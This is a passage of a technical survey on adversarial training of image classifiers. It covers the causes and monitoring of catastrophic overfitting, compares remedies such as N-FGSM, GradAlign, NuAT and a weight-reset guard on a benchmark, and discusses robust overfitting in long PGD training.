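### Smaller perturbations become more harmful

When the loss is highly curved, a network can fail at points between the clean image and the full-radius perturbation, which FGSM training does not cover. Kim and colleagues plotted a network's predictions along the FGSM direction, starting from a picture of a dog. After the collapse, the network gave the correct label at the clean image and at the full radius, but a wrong label in between. They call this decision boundary distortion.

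They measured distortion on images that the network classified correctly both unperturbed and under the full FGSM perturbation. For each image, they tried 100 smaller perturbations in the same direction and counted the image as distorted if any of them changed the network's prediction. In the 200-epoch run, distortion appeared at epoch 22, when robustness first collapsed, and disappeared when the network recovered. It returned with the final collapse and stayed high. Networks trained with two-step PGD or TRADES showed no distortion.

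Around the final collapse, the perturbations found by seven-step PGD also became smaller on average, and the squared length of the input gradient rose to about 35 times its earlier value. Both changes are consistent with a narrow region of errors close to the image, with the loss changing steeply at its edges.

Kim and colleagues attribute the distortion to the fixed length of the training perturbation. If every example lies at the full radius, the loss doesn't penalise errors at smaller perturbations. To test this, they trained a network on the smallest perturbation along the single-step direction that changed the predicted label, or on the full perturbation if none did. This network didn't collapse, but one trained with the same average perturbation size applied equally to all images did. Shortening perturbations on average, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion see as the main benefit of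 a random start, therefore wasn't enough to prevent collapse here.

Catastrophic overfitting seems to come from combining a fixed perturbation length with a direction based on a single gradient. Fixed length can't be the whole cause, because models trained with ten-step PGD stay robust even when all training perturbations are at corners of the allowed region, with every coordinate at the full radius.

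The distortion explanation fits DeepFool training less well. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found no new boundary along the training perturbation in collapsed DeepFool networks. Larger perturbations were still more harmful than smaller ones, but the attack had begun to produce perturbations too small to have any effect. A steeper gradient at the image could explain this, because DeepFool estimates how far to move by dividing the gap between class scores by the size of the gradient. Distortion therefore seems to be the form that collapse takes under FGSM. With both attacks, a single linear approximation stops providing useful information.

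### Small gradients that change sign

FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so if an entry changes from 0.001 to −0.001, the perturbation in that coordinate jumps from 8 to −8 at a radius of 8. *ZeroGrad* argues that such reversals cause catastrophic overfitting. Adversarially trained networks tend to have many gradient entries near zero late in training, so a small change in the weights could alter the attack in many coordinates at once.

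In a mathematical version of the argument, the paper differentiates the FGSM loss with respect to the weights, including their effect on the attack. The sign function jumps at zero, where its derivative is infinite. Near a minimum of this loss, the ordinary weight gradient has to balance an infinite term, which suggests a sudden, very large update.

The weakness of this argument is that FGSM training doesn't minimise this loss. The code treats the perturbation as a constant when it updates the weights, so nothing in particular drives training towards such a minimum. The argument also requires a gradient entry to be zero at the clean image and non-zero at the perturbed one, which already means that the loss isn't locally linear. If it were, reversing a coordinate of the perturbation where the gradient is tiny would barely change the loss.

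The experiments are more persuasive than the derivation. In an FGSM-RS run with a step of 2ε, the weights of three convolution kernels changed far more in the epoch of the collapse than in any other. The perturbations for the same batch of images also changed sharply from one epoch to the next. When the smallest 35% of gradient entries in each image were ignored during training, this jump disappeared and the network stayed robust.

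These measurements were taken once per epoch, but the collapse takes only a fraction of an epoch, so they can't show whether the large weight change came first. *ZeroGrad* does not explain why a large update should destroy robustness, and notes that not every small gradient entry is fragile. On SVHN, the method had to ignore 70% of the entries to prevent a collapse. The paper suggests this is because house-number images contain more irrelevant background.

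### Does the network learn to read the perturbation?

Zhao and colleagues return to the idea behind label leaking and compare collapsed networks with backdoored ones. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a fixed pattern, the trigger, to some training images and gives them a chosen label. The network learns to assign that label to any image with the trigger, while still working normally on other images. "Unlearnable" datasets use a similar method to stop others from training on them. Their images contain patterns related to the correct labels, so a network learns the patterns and fails on clean images.

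By this account, single-step perturbations contain a weak trigger for each class, and the collapsed network has learned a separate mapping from trigger to label. This would explain why it can do well on both FGSM examples and clean images. PGD perturbations lack the trigger, so the mapping doesn't help against them.

To test this, they estimated each class's trigger by keeping a running average of its perturbation signs, and added a loss term that discouraged perturbations from matching that estimate. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, FGSM-RS finished at 21.0% accuracy under 50-step PGD with this term and 0% without it. The term also prevented collapse on CIFAR-100 and with a second architecture.

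Collapsed networks also had more weights far from their layer's average. Penalising these outliers kept training stable, while ordinary ℓ2 regularisation didn't. One epoch of fine-tuning on clean images, a standard way to remove a backdoor, restored stable training in collapsed networks, but they tended to collapse again.

These results show that treatments designed for backdoors can help, but they do not establish that a trigger exists, because a loss term can stabilise training for reasons unrelated to the one that inspired it. One of the paper's measurements seems to be evidence against a trigger. The perturbation signs differed clearly between classes in the stable network, but their distributions overlapped completely in the collapsed network. If perturbations reveal the label, one would expect the reverse. The paper's explanation is that the trigger is only a small component of the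 perturbation.

The best evidence for their view may be Kim and colleagues' finding that FGSM corrected most of the network's mistakes, which is hard to explain unless the perturbation carries information about the label. But the finding doesn't show that this information takes the form of one pattern per class. Most of the experiments on triggers also use a radius of 16/255, twice the standard one.

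### Drifting weights

These explanations all concern the loss around an image or the perturbation. In a recent single-author preprint with few runs per experiment, Pan examines what happens to the weights. Pan retrained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and saved the current weights and their exponential moving average (EMA) every 100 batches. The EMA is a running average that mixes in a small part of the current weights after each update. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 with three different seeds.

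| Measured 100 batches apart | Current weights, before | Current weights, after | Averaged weights, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% | 44–46% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% | – |
| Cosine between the training attack and PGD | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75–0.83 |

Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones and recomputed the training attack at each point. Across 12 such pairs, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along the path. For the six pairs from after the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69–77% of its starting value, mostly in the last 40% of the path. The robust and collapsed networks thus have nearly the same training loss, with no loss barrier between them.

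This explains well why training doesn't repair the damage. Gradient descent corrects a change in the weights only if the change raises the loss, and this change barely raises it. The explanation also fits *ZeroGrad*'s finding that the weights move a long way during the collapse, since a large move doesn't have to affect the loss on FGSM examples.

It is less clear what pushes the weights in this direction. Pan suggests that random noise in the updates moves them, while averaging cancels the noise. This would be true of averaging the individual random steps, but the EMA averages the positions of the weights, and the average position of a random walk also drifts, with about a third of the variance of the walk itself. Pan also concedes that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent direction and eventually moves the average too, so the noise explanation doesn't fit the networks in which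 the drift was measured.

A simpler reason why the averaged weights survive the event is that they change slowly. The EMA keeps 99.95% of its old value at each update, so the last 100 batches contribute only about 5% of it, and any change over that span would hardly affect it. Longer records are more informative. Among 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from a public benchmark, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four runs and stayed robust to the end of training in seven. In each of nine CIFAR-100 runs, they collapsed 1 to 29 epochs later.

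The results for the averaged weights also depend on recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics from 4,096 training images, because these networks score no better than chance with their old statistics.

Pan's measurements show that the damage in a deep network is spread widely. Although the eight weight arrays that changed most contained 58% of the total squared change, restoring the arrays with the largest changes to their earlier values raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network. The four-filter network, where removing a single filter restored most of the local linearity, may therefore be a poor model of how larger networks fail.

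Images also fail at different times. Of the images on which the network initially resisted attacks, about 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image. The correct class tended to have only a small lead over the others on these images. Images failed in a similar order in a second training run, so which ones fail early is partly predictable.

### Monitoring a training run

Monitoring requires an attack that the network doesn't train on. A reasonable default for single-step training is to run PGD-10 at the training radius after every epoch, on about 1,000 held-out images. With steps of 2/255 at a radius of 8/255, ten steps can cross the cube from any random start. The check takes about 10,000 forward-backward passes, while one epoch of single-step training on 49,000 images takes 98,000, so it adds about a tenth to the computation.

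Wong and colleagues checked for collapse on training images, which works too because a collapse affects both training and held-out images. Checking held-out images also reveals robust overfitting.

Three-step attacks can greatly overstate robustness. During the collapse that Pan recorded, accuracy under three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, while the network misclassified most images under PGD-10. Three such steps move a coordinate by at most 6/255, less than the radius of 8/255, but that limit can't explain why accuracy rose. The gradients near the image had stopped leading to harmful perturbations, which is a form of gradient masking, and three steps weren't enough to get past that region. Someone who relied on the three-step attack would have chosen the collapsed network as the best one.

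An alarm for catastrophic overfitting should compare robust accuracy with its best value so far. In 600 epochs of healthy training with Pan's method, accuracy under PGD-10 never fell more than 6.5 percentage points below its previous best. In the first bad epoch of each collapse, it fell by at least 9.6 points, so Pan set the threshold at eight points. On 1,000 images, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so a drop of eight points is unlikely to be noise. The threshold comes from one method, though, and accuracy may fluctuate more in other settings. The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is a less reliable signal because it can be 15 points in healthy runs.

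Checking once per epoch detects a collapse only after it has happened. In a run with checkpoints saved every 25 batches, the collapse took about 75 batches. Li and colleagues saw networks collapse and recover between epoch checks. Pan found no epoch-level statistic that gave a consistent warning. For example, the variance and autocorrelation of the accuracy curves gave a signal in only three of the 11 benchmark runs.

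The cosine between the training attack and a PGD perturbation, measured every 50 batches, did give some warning. It fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy dropped. Tracking it takes one PGD-10 run every 50 batches, which adds about ten passes to the 100 that training already makes in that interval. This is worth doing when a run uses a lot of compute or is close to a known limit. For most runs, saving the weights every epoch and going back to the last good ones after an alarm is simpler.

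PGD-10 can also miss a collapse. One of Pan's checkpoints had 43.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. The collapse was visible in its other measurements, since accuracy under FGSM was 74.0% and the cosine had fallen to 0.055.

In another run, PGD-10 accuracy (59.2%) and the cosine (0.85) both looked healthy on the held-out images, but test accuracy under 50-step PGD was 25.6%. Pan thinks the network had memorised the held-out images, which shouldn't be possible if training never used them. Clean test accuracy was 92.6%, compared with about 80% for healthy networks trained the same way. An unexplained jump in clean or FGSM accuracy is therefore a reason to run a 50-step attack with restarts immediately, even if the regular check looks fine.

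## Preventing catastrophic overfitting, and what each remedy costs

The simplest response to a collapse is to stop training and keep the last good weights. This needs no computation beyond the regular checks, but the saved network is usually worse than a fully trained one. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran FGSM-RS for 110 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Training collapsed around epoch 74, and the final network scored 0% under AutoAttack. The best saved network scored 37.1%, but its clean accuracy was 73.8%, ten points below the final network's. Their schedule lowers the learning rate at epoch 100, so a network saved before the collapse misses the phase in which accuracy usually rises most. The reduction in robust accuracy also grows with the radius. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 22.2% robust accuracy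 from FGSM-RS with early stopping and 30.7% from ten-step PGD.

Another simple remedy is to add a second attack step, which raises the number of passes per update from two to three. This is usually enough at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and Jia and colleagues trained with two-step PGD for 110 epochs without collapse, but it is unreliable at 16/255. A more elaborate remedy is therefore worth using only if it takes fewer than three passes, reaches higher accuracy or works at larger radii.

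### Changing the start or the step

N-FGSM, short for Noise-FGSM, costs the same as FGSM-RS. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, made two changes to the attack. They draw the starting noise from a cube twice as wide, and they don't clip the result to the radius:

η ← random values, uniform between −2ε and 2ε

x_train = x + η + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x + η)

At a radius of 8, a coordinate can end up 24 units from its clean value, three times as far as the test attack may move it. The justification is that the noise is data augmentation, like a random crop, so the attack should be centred on the noisy image.

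Wider noise works badly if the code still clips the perturbation to the radius. Suppose the radius and the step are both 8 and the gradient is positive. With noise between −8 and 8, the sign step changes the clipped result by 6 units on average. With noise between −16 and 16, the average falls to 4, because a quarter of the coordinates start above 8 and are clipped to 8 with or without the step. Without clipping, the step always adds its full 8 units. In the experiments, clipping lowered robust accuracy, and the drop was larger with more noise.

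In a 30-epoch run at 8/255, N-FGSM reached 80.6% clean accuracy and 48.1% robust accuracy, roughly matching the 48.4% robust accuracy of two-step PGD while using two thirds as many passes. It also avoided collapse at larger radii, though not always with the default noise. It needed noise up to 3ε on SVHN at 12/255, and up to 4ε for a wider network on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. With noise up to ε, increasing the step size from 1.25ε to 1.5ε reduced robust accuracy from 49.7% to zero.

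These results count against the idea that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation. The root-mean-square perturbation is about 12.2/255 in N-FGSM, compared with 8/255 in plain FGSM and 7.1/255 in FGSM-RS.

On ImageNet at 6/255, de Jorge and colleagues found that plain FGSM collapsed (0.1%), while FGSM-RS (16.5%) and N-FGSM (17.1%) did not. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found the reverse for FGSM and FGSM-RS, so neither result is strong evidence about which of those two is safer there.

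Jia and colleagues' method, FGSM-PGI, replaces the random start with an earlier perturbation. One version reuses the previous batch's perturbation, and another stores a perturbation for every training image and starts from it in the next epoch. The stored perturbation is out of date, but it is only the starting point for a new gradient step, so the attack resembles two-step PGD with the first step computed earlier.

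A third version accumulates each image's gradient signs over all epochs with a decay factor of 0.3 and uses the sign of the total to build the next start. Jia and colleagues report that this works best, with 49.0% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 47.9% for the previous-epoch version. But the two versions should be almost identical under the printed formulas, because the older signs can add up to at most 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 + …, or about 0.43, so the newest sign, with weight 1, always determines the sign of the total. The difference must come from chance or from code that departs from the formulas.

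FGSM-PGI also adds a penalty to the loss, λ times the squared distance between the network's outputs at the start and end of the attack step. In the CIFAR-10 ablation, this penalty contributes more than the choice of starting point does.

| Version | AutoAttack, best saved network | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 37.1% | 51 |
| Accumulated start only | 44.0% | 51 |
| Random start with the penalty | 46.8% | 73 |
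| Accumulated start with the penalty | 49.0% | 73 |

The start itself takes no additional passes, but the penalty makes training 43% slower. Storing one perturbation per image at 32-bit precision takes about 0.6 GB for CIFAR-10 and about 770 GB for ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels. Jia and colleagues therefore used the previous-batch version on ImageNet, which scored 14.3% under 50-step PGD at 8/255, while FGSM-RS collapsed to zero.

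*SORA* shortens the attack step when the loss becomes curved. The pass that updates the weights can also return the input gradient g′ at the perturbed image for almost no extra work. The method compares g′ with the gradient g that produced the attack:

v = (sign(g₁)g′₁ + sign(g₂)g′₂ + …) / (|g₁| + |g₂| + …)

If the loss is linear, v equals 1. The method keeps a running average of v and sets the largest allowed step to α₀/(1 − v), up to a cap, where α₀ is a constant. At v = 0.99 this is 100α₀, and at v = 0.9 it is 10α₀. The method then draws a separate step for each coordinate, between zero and that maximum.

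The cosine between g and g′ can also give early warning of collapse, with almost no extra computation. In one FGSM run, it began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD diverged. *SORA* reports that its method prevents collapse on several datasets with the same settings.

### Adding a penalty to the loss

GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, penalises the loss of local linearity directly. To the loss on the FGSM example it adds

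λ · [1 − cos(gradient at x, gradient at x + η)]

where η is a random offset inside the cube. The bracket is one minus the gradient alignment, so it rises sharply in a collapse. The penalty depends only on the gradients' directions, so the network can't reduce it just by shrinking them.

GradAlign prevented collapse at radii up to 32/255 and in runs of up to 200 epochs, but it makes training about three times slower than FGSM. Its penalty contains gradients with respect to the input, so computing the weight update requires differentiating through those gradients (double backpropagation). FGSM takes two passes per update, so roughly six passes would fit in the same time as a GradAlign update, enough for five-step PGD. GradAlign's results at 8/255 don't justify the extra time, since it scored 48.1% in de Jorge and colleagues' runs, the same as N-FGSM.

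GradAlign can also be hard to tune. For a wide network on SVHN, de Jorge and colleagues found no competitive setting at radii of 6/255 or more, and some or all runs at each setting predicted one class for nearly every input. GradAlign may be more useful when added to a short multi-step attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it stopped two-step PGD from collapsing at 16/255 and improved its robustness.

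ELLE, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024, also encourages local linearity but avoids double backpropagation. It picks two random points a and b in the cube and a third point c = (1 − t)a + tb between them, then penalises

[L(c) − (1 − t)L(a) − tL(b)]²

If the loss is 1 at a and 2 at b, a linear loss would be 1.5 at the midpoint. If the measured loss there is 2.5, the penalty is 1. The formula uses only loss values, so an ordinary backward pass is enough to compute the penalty's gradient.

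*Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024) introduces AAER, a method based on abnormal adversarial examples, which are images whose loss falls after an attack step that should raise it. They occur in a collapsing network, and a few appear before the collapse. AAER penalises their number and how much the attack changes the network's outputs on them. According to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), this takes negligible extra computation.

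Nuclear-norm training (NuAT) looks at a whole batch at once. It subtracts the network's outputs on clean images from those on perturbed images, arranges the differences in a matrix with one row per image, and penalises the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. Suppose the attack changes the outputs on two images by (3, 0) each. The nuclear norm is then √18, or about 4.2. If it changes one by (3, 0) and the other by (0, 3), the norm is 6, although the squared changes still add up to 18. The penalty is therefore heavier when the attack pushes different images in different directions. (Pan describes it the other way round, as a penalty on differences concentrated in a few directions.)

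Standard NuAT overfits catastrophically at larger radii. In *Make Some Noise*, NuAT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 71% at a radius of 10/255 to 80% at 16/255, the usual sign that the model is no longer robust to real attacks. Combining NuAT's penalty with N-FGSM prevented this overfitting, and clean accuracy at 16/255 was a more plausible 53%.

### Resetting the weights

Pan's remedy reverses the collapse after it happens. After every epoch, a "guard" checks PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. If accuracy has dropped by more than Pan's eight-point threshold, the guard replaces the current weights with their moving average (EMA), which often stays robust for longer. It allows at most five resets, at least three epochs apart. Without this waiting period, the guard could reset the weights every epoch, because the average's accuracy starts below the earlier peak.

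The guard adds no computation if training already runs PGD-10 once per epoch, but it needs a training method whose average stays robust. Pan's method combines ordinary loss on clean images, the nuclear-norm penalty and a penalty on the squared difference between the outputs for the clean and perturbed versions of each image. A CIFAR-10 run takes 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the best two-pass methods and about two hours for PGD. With plain FGSM, whose average also eventually becomes less robust, the guard reached only 38.3% accuracy under AutoAttack.

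Without the guard, two of Pan's four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed and scored about 7.5% under AutoAttack. With it, all four scored between 50.2% and 50.6%. In this main result, the guard prevented only one of the two collapses, because it never fired for the other seed. That run presumably survived because of some other difference between the runs.

The rescued seed is good evidence that the reset works if it comes in time, but one epoch can decide the outcome. Resetting at a fixed epoch, with no alarm, gave 50.0%. With a threshold of ten points instead of eight, the guard fired an epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and the run ended at 7.9%. Pan also notes that four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

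### The FastAT Benchmark

Papers on these methods use different schedules and networks, so their scores are hard to compare. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with three seeds, using the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and data augmentation for every method, and no extra data. For Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger images, they used a close variant of the network. The perturbation radius was 8/255.

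The table lists accuracy under AutoAttack, in order of training time on CIFAR-10. It includes two methods not described above. FGSM-RS-CS changes FGSM-RS to make training converge more smoothly, and LIET is meant to remove information about the label during training. N-AAER is AAER combined with N-FGSM.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Seconds, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 ± 0.38% | 1,824 | 26.2% | 18.7% |
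| N-AAER | 47.38 ± 0.18% | 1,864 | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 | 21.4% | 16.3% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 | 24.9% | 18.8% |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 2,647 | 26.3% | 19.6% |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 2,943 | 21.2% | 18.8% |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 | 25.4% | 17.9% |
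| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 | 26.9% | 19.8% |

On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM improves on FGSM-RS by almost five points in about the same time. GradAlign is only 0.2 points better than N-FGSM and takes nearly three times as long. NuAT, LIET and FGSM-PGI all come within 0.6 points of the best PGD result in about 40% of the time. AAER seems to add almost no training time, as claimed, but it does not improve N-FGSM's result here.

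### Two traps in the comparison

The fair reference for the fast methods is PGD with weight averaging, which scores 50.49% on CIFAR-10. No fast method in the benchmark matches it there, and on the other datasets only LIET does, exceeding it by 0.1 points on Tiny ImageNet. Most fast methods beat the plain PGD row, some by almost six points, but that row evidently leaves out weight averaging. Pan and Yao write that they apply averaging to every method, yet they list PGD with and without it, and the averaged version scores 6.2 points higher. The plain version also uses slightly less memory, which is consistent with not storing a second copy of the weights.

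Checkpoint selection can also hide catastrophic overfitting. Pan and Yao test only the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, so a run that collapses halfway can still score respectably. Plain FGSM scores 37.3% with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, but when Pan retrained it under the same protocol, it collapsed around epoch 20 with all three seeds. The benchmark score comes from a network that selection and averaging rescued, so it is little evidence of whether the method can finish a run without collapsing.

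Reporting results for the last checkpoint as well as the best one would reveal catastrophic overfitting. Jia and colleagues report both. For FGSM-RS, the AutoAttack score falls from 18.3% at the best checkpoint to zero at the last on CIFAR-100, and from 14.1% to zero on Tiny ImageNet. For their own method on CIFAR-10, the two checkpoints score the same.

Selection can also pick a collapsed network if its PGD-10 accuracy is misleadingly high. This probably happened with ELLE, whose mean and standard deviation on CIFAR-10 are consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. The same calculation gives the run near 3% an accuracy of about 47% under PGD-10 and 88% on clean images, so selection by PGD-10 accuracy would not have excluded it.

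### Harder datasets

LIET and FGSM-PGI stay near the top on all three datasets, but NuAT falls from the best fast method on CIFAR-10 to among the worst on the other two, so the ranking is less consistent than Pan and Yao say. A bug in the benchmark probably doesn't explain NuAT's drop, since Jia and colleagues, using separate code, measured 11.3% for NuAT on CIFAR-100 and 10.3% on Tiny ImageNet.

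The strength of the penalty seems to be the main problem. In Pan's method, which has the same nuclear-norm term, a weight of 4 worked on CIFAR-10 but gave only 11.2% on CIFAR-100 and 7.8% on Tiny ImageNet. Reducing the weight to about 1 raised these scores to about 26% and 20%. NuAT might therefore recover with tuning, but tuning takes several runs and uses up the time a fast method is supposed to save.

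N-AAER also fails on Tiny ImageNet. Pan lists its score there as 8.7% with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, so at least one run must have done very badly. GradAlign remains robust but has no speed advantage. It took 35,944 seconds, while PGD with weight averaging took 28,573 and scored almost two points higher. FGSM-PGI needed 18.6 GB of GPU memory for its stored perturbations and other data, about four times as much as N-FGSM.

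Pan's guarded method has the highest scores of any fast method on all three datasets, at 50.45%, 27.15% and 20.47%. Pan is also the first author of the benchmark and of LIET, the strongest competitor on the two harder datasets. Pan took the competitors' scores from the benchmark without retraining those methods, but adjusted the new method's penalty weights for each dataset, which gives it an advantage. Its leads over LIET are only about half a point. The code and logs are public, but until someone else checks the results, these small leads are weak evidence that the method is better. The scores on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet also don't show whether the guard works, because it never fired in those runs.

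### Choosing by radius and compute

N-FGSM is a sensible default at radii small enough for almost any method to work (up to about 6/255 on CIFAR-10), because it takes no more compute than FGSM-RS and leaves a wider margin before catastrophic overfitting.

At 8/255, N-FGSM is still the simplest choice when compute is very limited. FGSM-RS-CS scored about a point higher on both CIFAR datasets in similar time, so it is worth trying if its code is easy to adopt. FGSM-PGI and LIET come close to PGD's accuracy on all three datasets in about 40% of the time, and LIET needs much less memory. Anyone with working PGD code may prefer to set the number of steps to two, which needs no new loss terms. For a final network, PGD with weight averaging is the safest way to get the highest robustness.

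The benchmark provides no guidance for radii above 8/255. Of the options with good evidence, N-FGSM needs the least compute, but the noise may need to be wider than the default, and the final network's robustness should be checked with a strong attack. Ten-step PGD is better if the compute is available, and it leads GradAlign by about four points at 16/255.

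## Robust overfitting in long multi-step training

Ten-step PGD training avoids the sudden collapse of single-step training at ordinary radii, but long runs lead to a slower failure called robust overfitting. Robust accuracy on test images peaks, often just after a drop in the learning rate, and then declines until training ends, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising.

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) distinguish robust overfitting from catastrophic overfitting, which they had described earlier that year. Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden failure caused by training with a weak attack, and a stronger attack reveals it even on the training images. In robust overfitting, accuracy on test images declines over many epochs under the same attack used in training, while accuracy on the training images gives no sign of a problem.

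More attack steps usually prevent catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 56.8% to 48.6% with ten-step PGD training, and from 46.3% to 40.2% with FGSM-RS at a step size small enough to avoid catastrophic overfitting. Rice and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is caused by how robustness generalises from training images to new ones, not by the strength of the attack.

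### How much robustness is lost

Rice and colleagues compared the best checkpoint of each run with the average over its last five epochs. They trained for 200 epochs on both CIFAR datasets and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. On ImageNet, they continued training robust models that another group had released.

| Dataset and threat model | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, end | Clean accuracy, best | Clean accuracy, end |
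|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

The clean-accuracy columns are for the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy. That checkpoint was chosen using the test set, so the table exaggerates the gap, but probably not by much. When Rice and colleagues instead used 1,000 held-out training images to choose the checkpoint of an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, it scored 53.1% on the test set, against 53.3% for the best checkpoint in hindsight. The ImageNet result is harder to interpret. Robust accuracy had a standard deviation of almost nine points over the last five epochs, and clean accuracy collapsed too, so the run may simply have been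 unstable.

Rice and colleagues' most influential claim is that early stopping could match "virtually all" recent improvements on PGD training. Their main evidence is a comparison with TRADES, whose reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.6%. With the same architecture and the same 20-step test, plain PGD training reached 57.7% at its best checkpoint. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%, under a slightly stronger attack. The published TRADES code stops one epoch after the learning rate drops, so in the original comparison only TRADES was stopped early.

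The claim has held up well for TRADES. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found that the best TRADES checkpoint beat the best checkpoint from plain PGD training by less than a point under AutoAttack on two architectures. Some later methods, described below, do better than early stopping alone.

### The role of the learning rate

Wang and colleagues moved the learning-rate drop to different epochs and found that robust overfitting followed each time, but didn't occur without a drop. Dividing the learning rate by a larger factor made the overfitting worse. On SVHN, however, Rice and colleagues saw robust accuracy decline before the first drop. That run started at a learning rate of 0.01, which their CIFAR runs reached only after the first drop, so a low learning rate seems to matter more than the drop itself.

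A gentler learning-rate schedule doesn't solve robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues tried linear, cosine and cyclic schedules, and the models still overfitted in long runs with all three. The best checkpoints from these schedules were also worse than the best from a schedule with a sudden drop.

Wang and colleagues explain this through non-robust features, patterns that help predict the class but that a small perturbation can change. The network can't fit these patterns precisely in the perturbed training images at a high learning rate, but at a low one it can draw a more complicated boundary around individual images and memorise them. To check this, they collected perturbed training images that fooled the network at epoch 60 and showed them to it again after epoch 150. The network classified fewer than 25% of them correctly without a learning-rate drop and most of them correctly with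 one, but the drop did not improve robust accuracy on test images.

Memorisation could be harmless, so it doesn't by itself explain why test accuracy falls. Suppose the attack adds dog-like patterns to a training image of a cat. By learning to label the result "cat", the network learns to associate some dog-like patterns with cats. An attacker can then make the network label a test image of a dog "cat" by adding more dog-like patterns, which should be easier than adding cat-like ones.

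This predicts that if training images of cats were often mistaken for dogs before the drop, test images of dogs will be mistaken for cats more often afterwards. Wang and colleagues found this correlation across pairs of classes. It grew after the drop and stayed close to zero in a run without a drop. This is fairly strong support for the explanation, because a general loss of accuracy would not obviously produce errors in the reverse direction.

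The account also fits Wang and colleagues' odd finding that robust overfitting got worse as they raised the radius from 0 to about 10/255, then became milder as they raised it further to 20/255. On this account, a weak attack adds little worth memorising, and a very strong one adds more than the network can memorise. Wang and colleagues increased the number of steps along with the radius, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of steps.

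### Features shared between classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) explain robust overfitting differently in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, through features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, appear on both cars and trucks. They help a network tell a car from a cat, but they also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car. Early in training, using wheels lowers the loss. Once the loss is low, the extra score for "truck" makes it harder to lower further, so the network relies more on features that only cars have. It then has fewer other features to use when an attack disrupts those.

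Wei and colleagues used adversarial test images to measure how much classes share features. For each class, they calculated how much each feature in the network's last layer contributed to the class score, then took the cosine between the resulting vectors for every pair of classes. They added up the positive cosines to get a sharing score, which is at most 90 for ten classes.

| Measure and radius in training | Epoch 10 | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
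|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing score, 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| Sharing score, 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| Sharing score, 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 |
| Robust accuracy, 8/255 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| Robust accuracy, 12/255 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| Robust accuracy, 16/255 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

Sharing rose until the best checkpoint and then fell. It fell less at the larger radii, where robust accuracy also declined less. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, under an ℓ2 limit, and in a vision transformer.

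This evidence is mostly correlational, and the account doesn't fully fit the table. At every radius, the last checkpoint shares less between classes than the network did at epoch 10, yet it is four to six points more robust, so sharing alone doesn't determine robustness. The score also drops to 2.1 in catastrophic overfitting, which has a different cause, so a low score may partly be a symptom of lost robustness.

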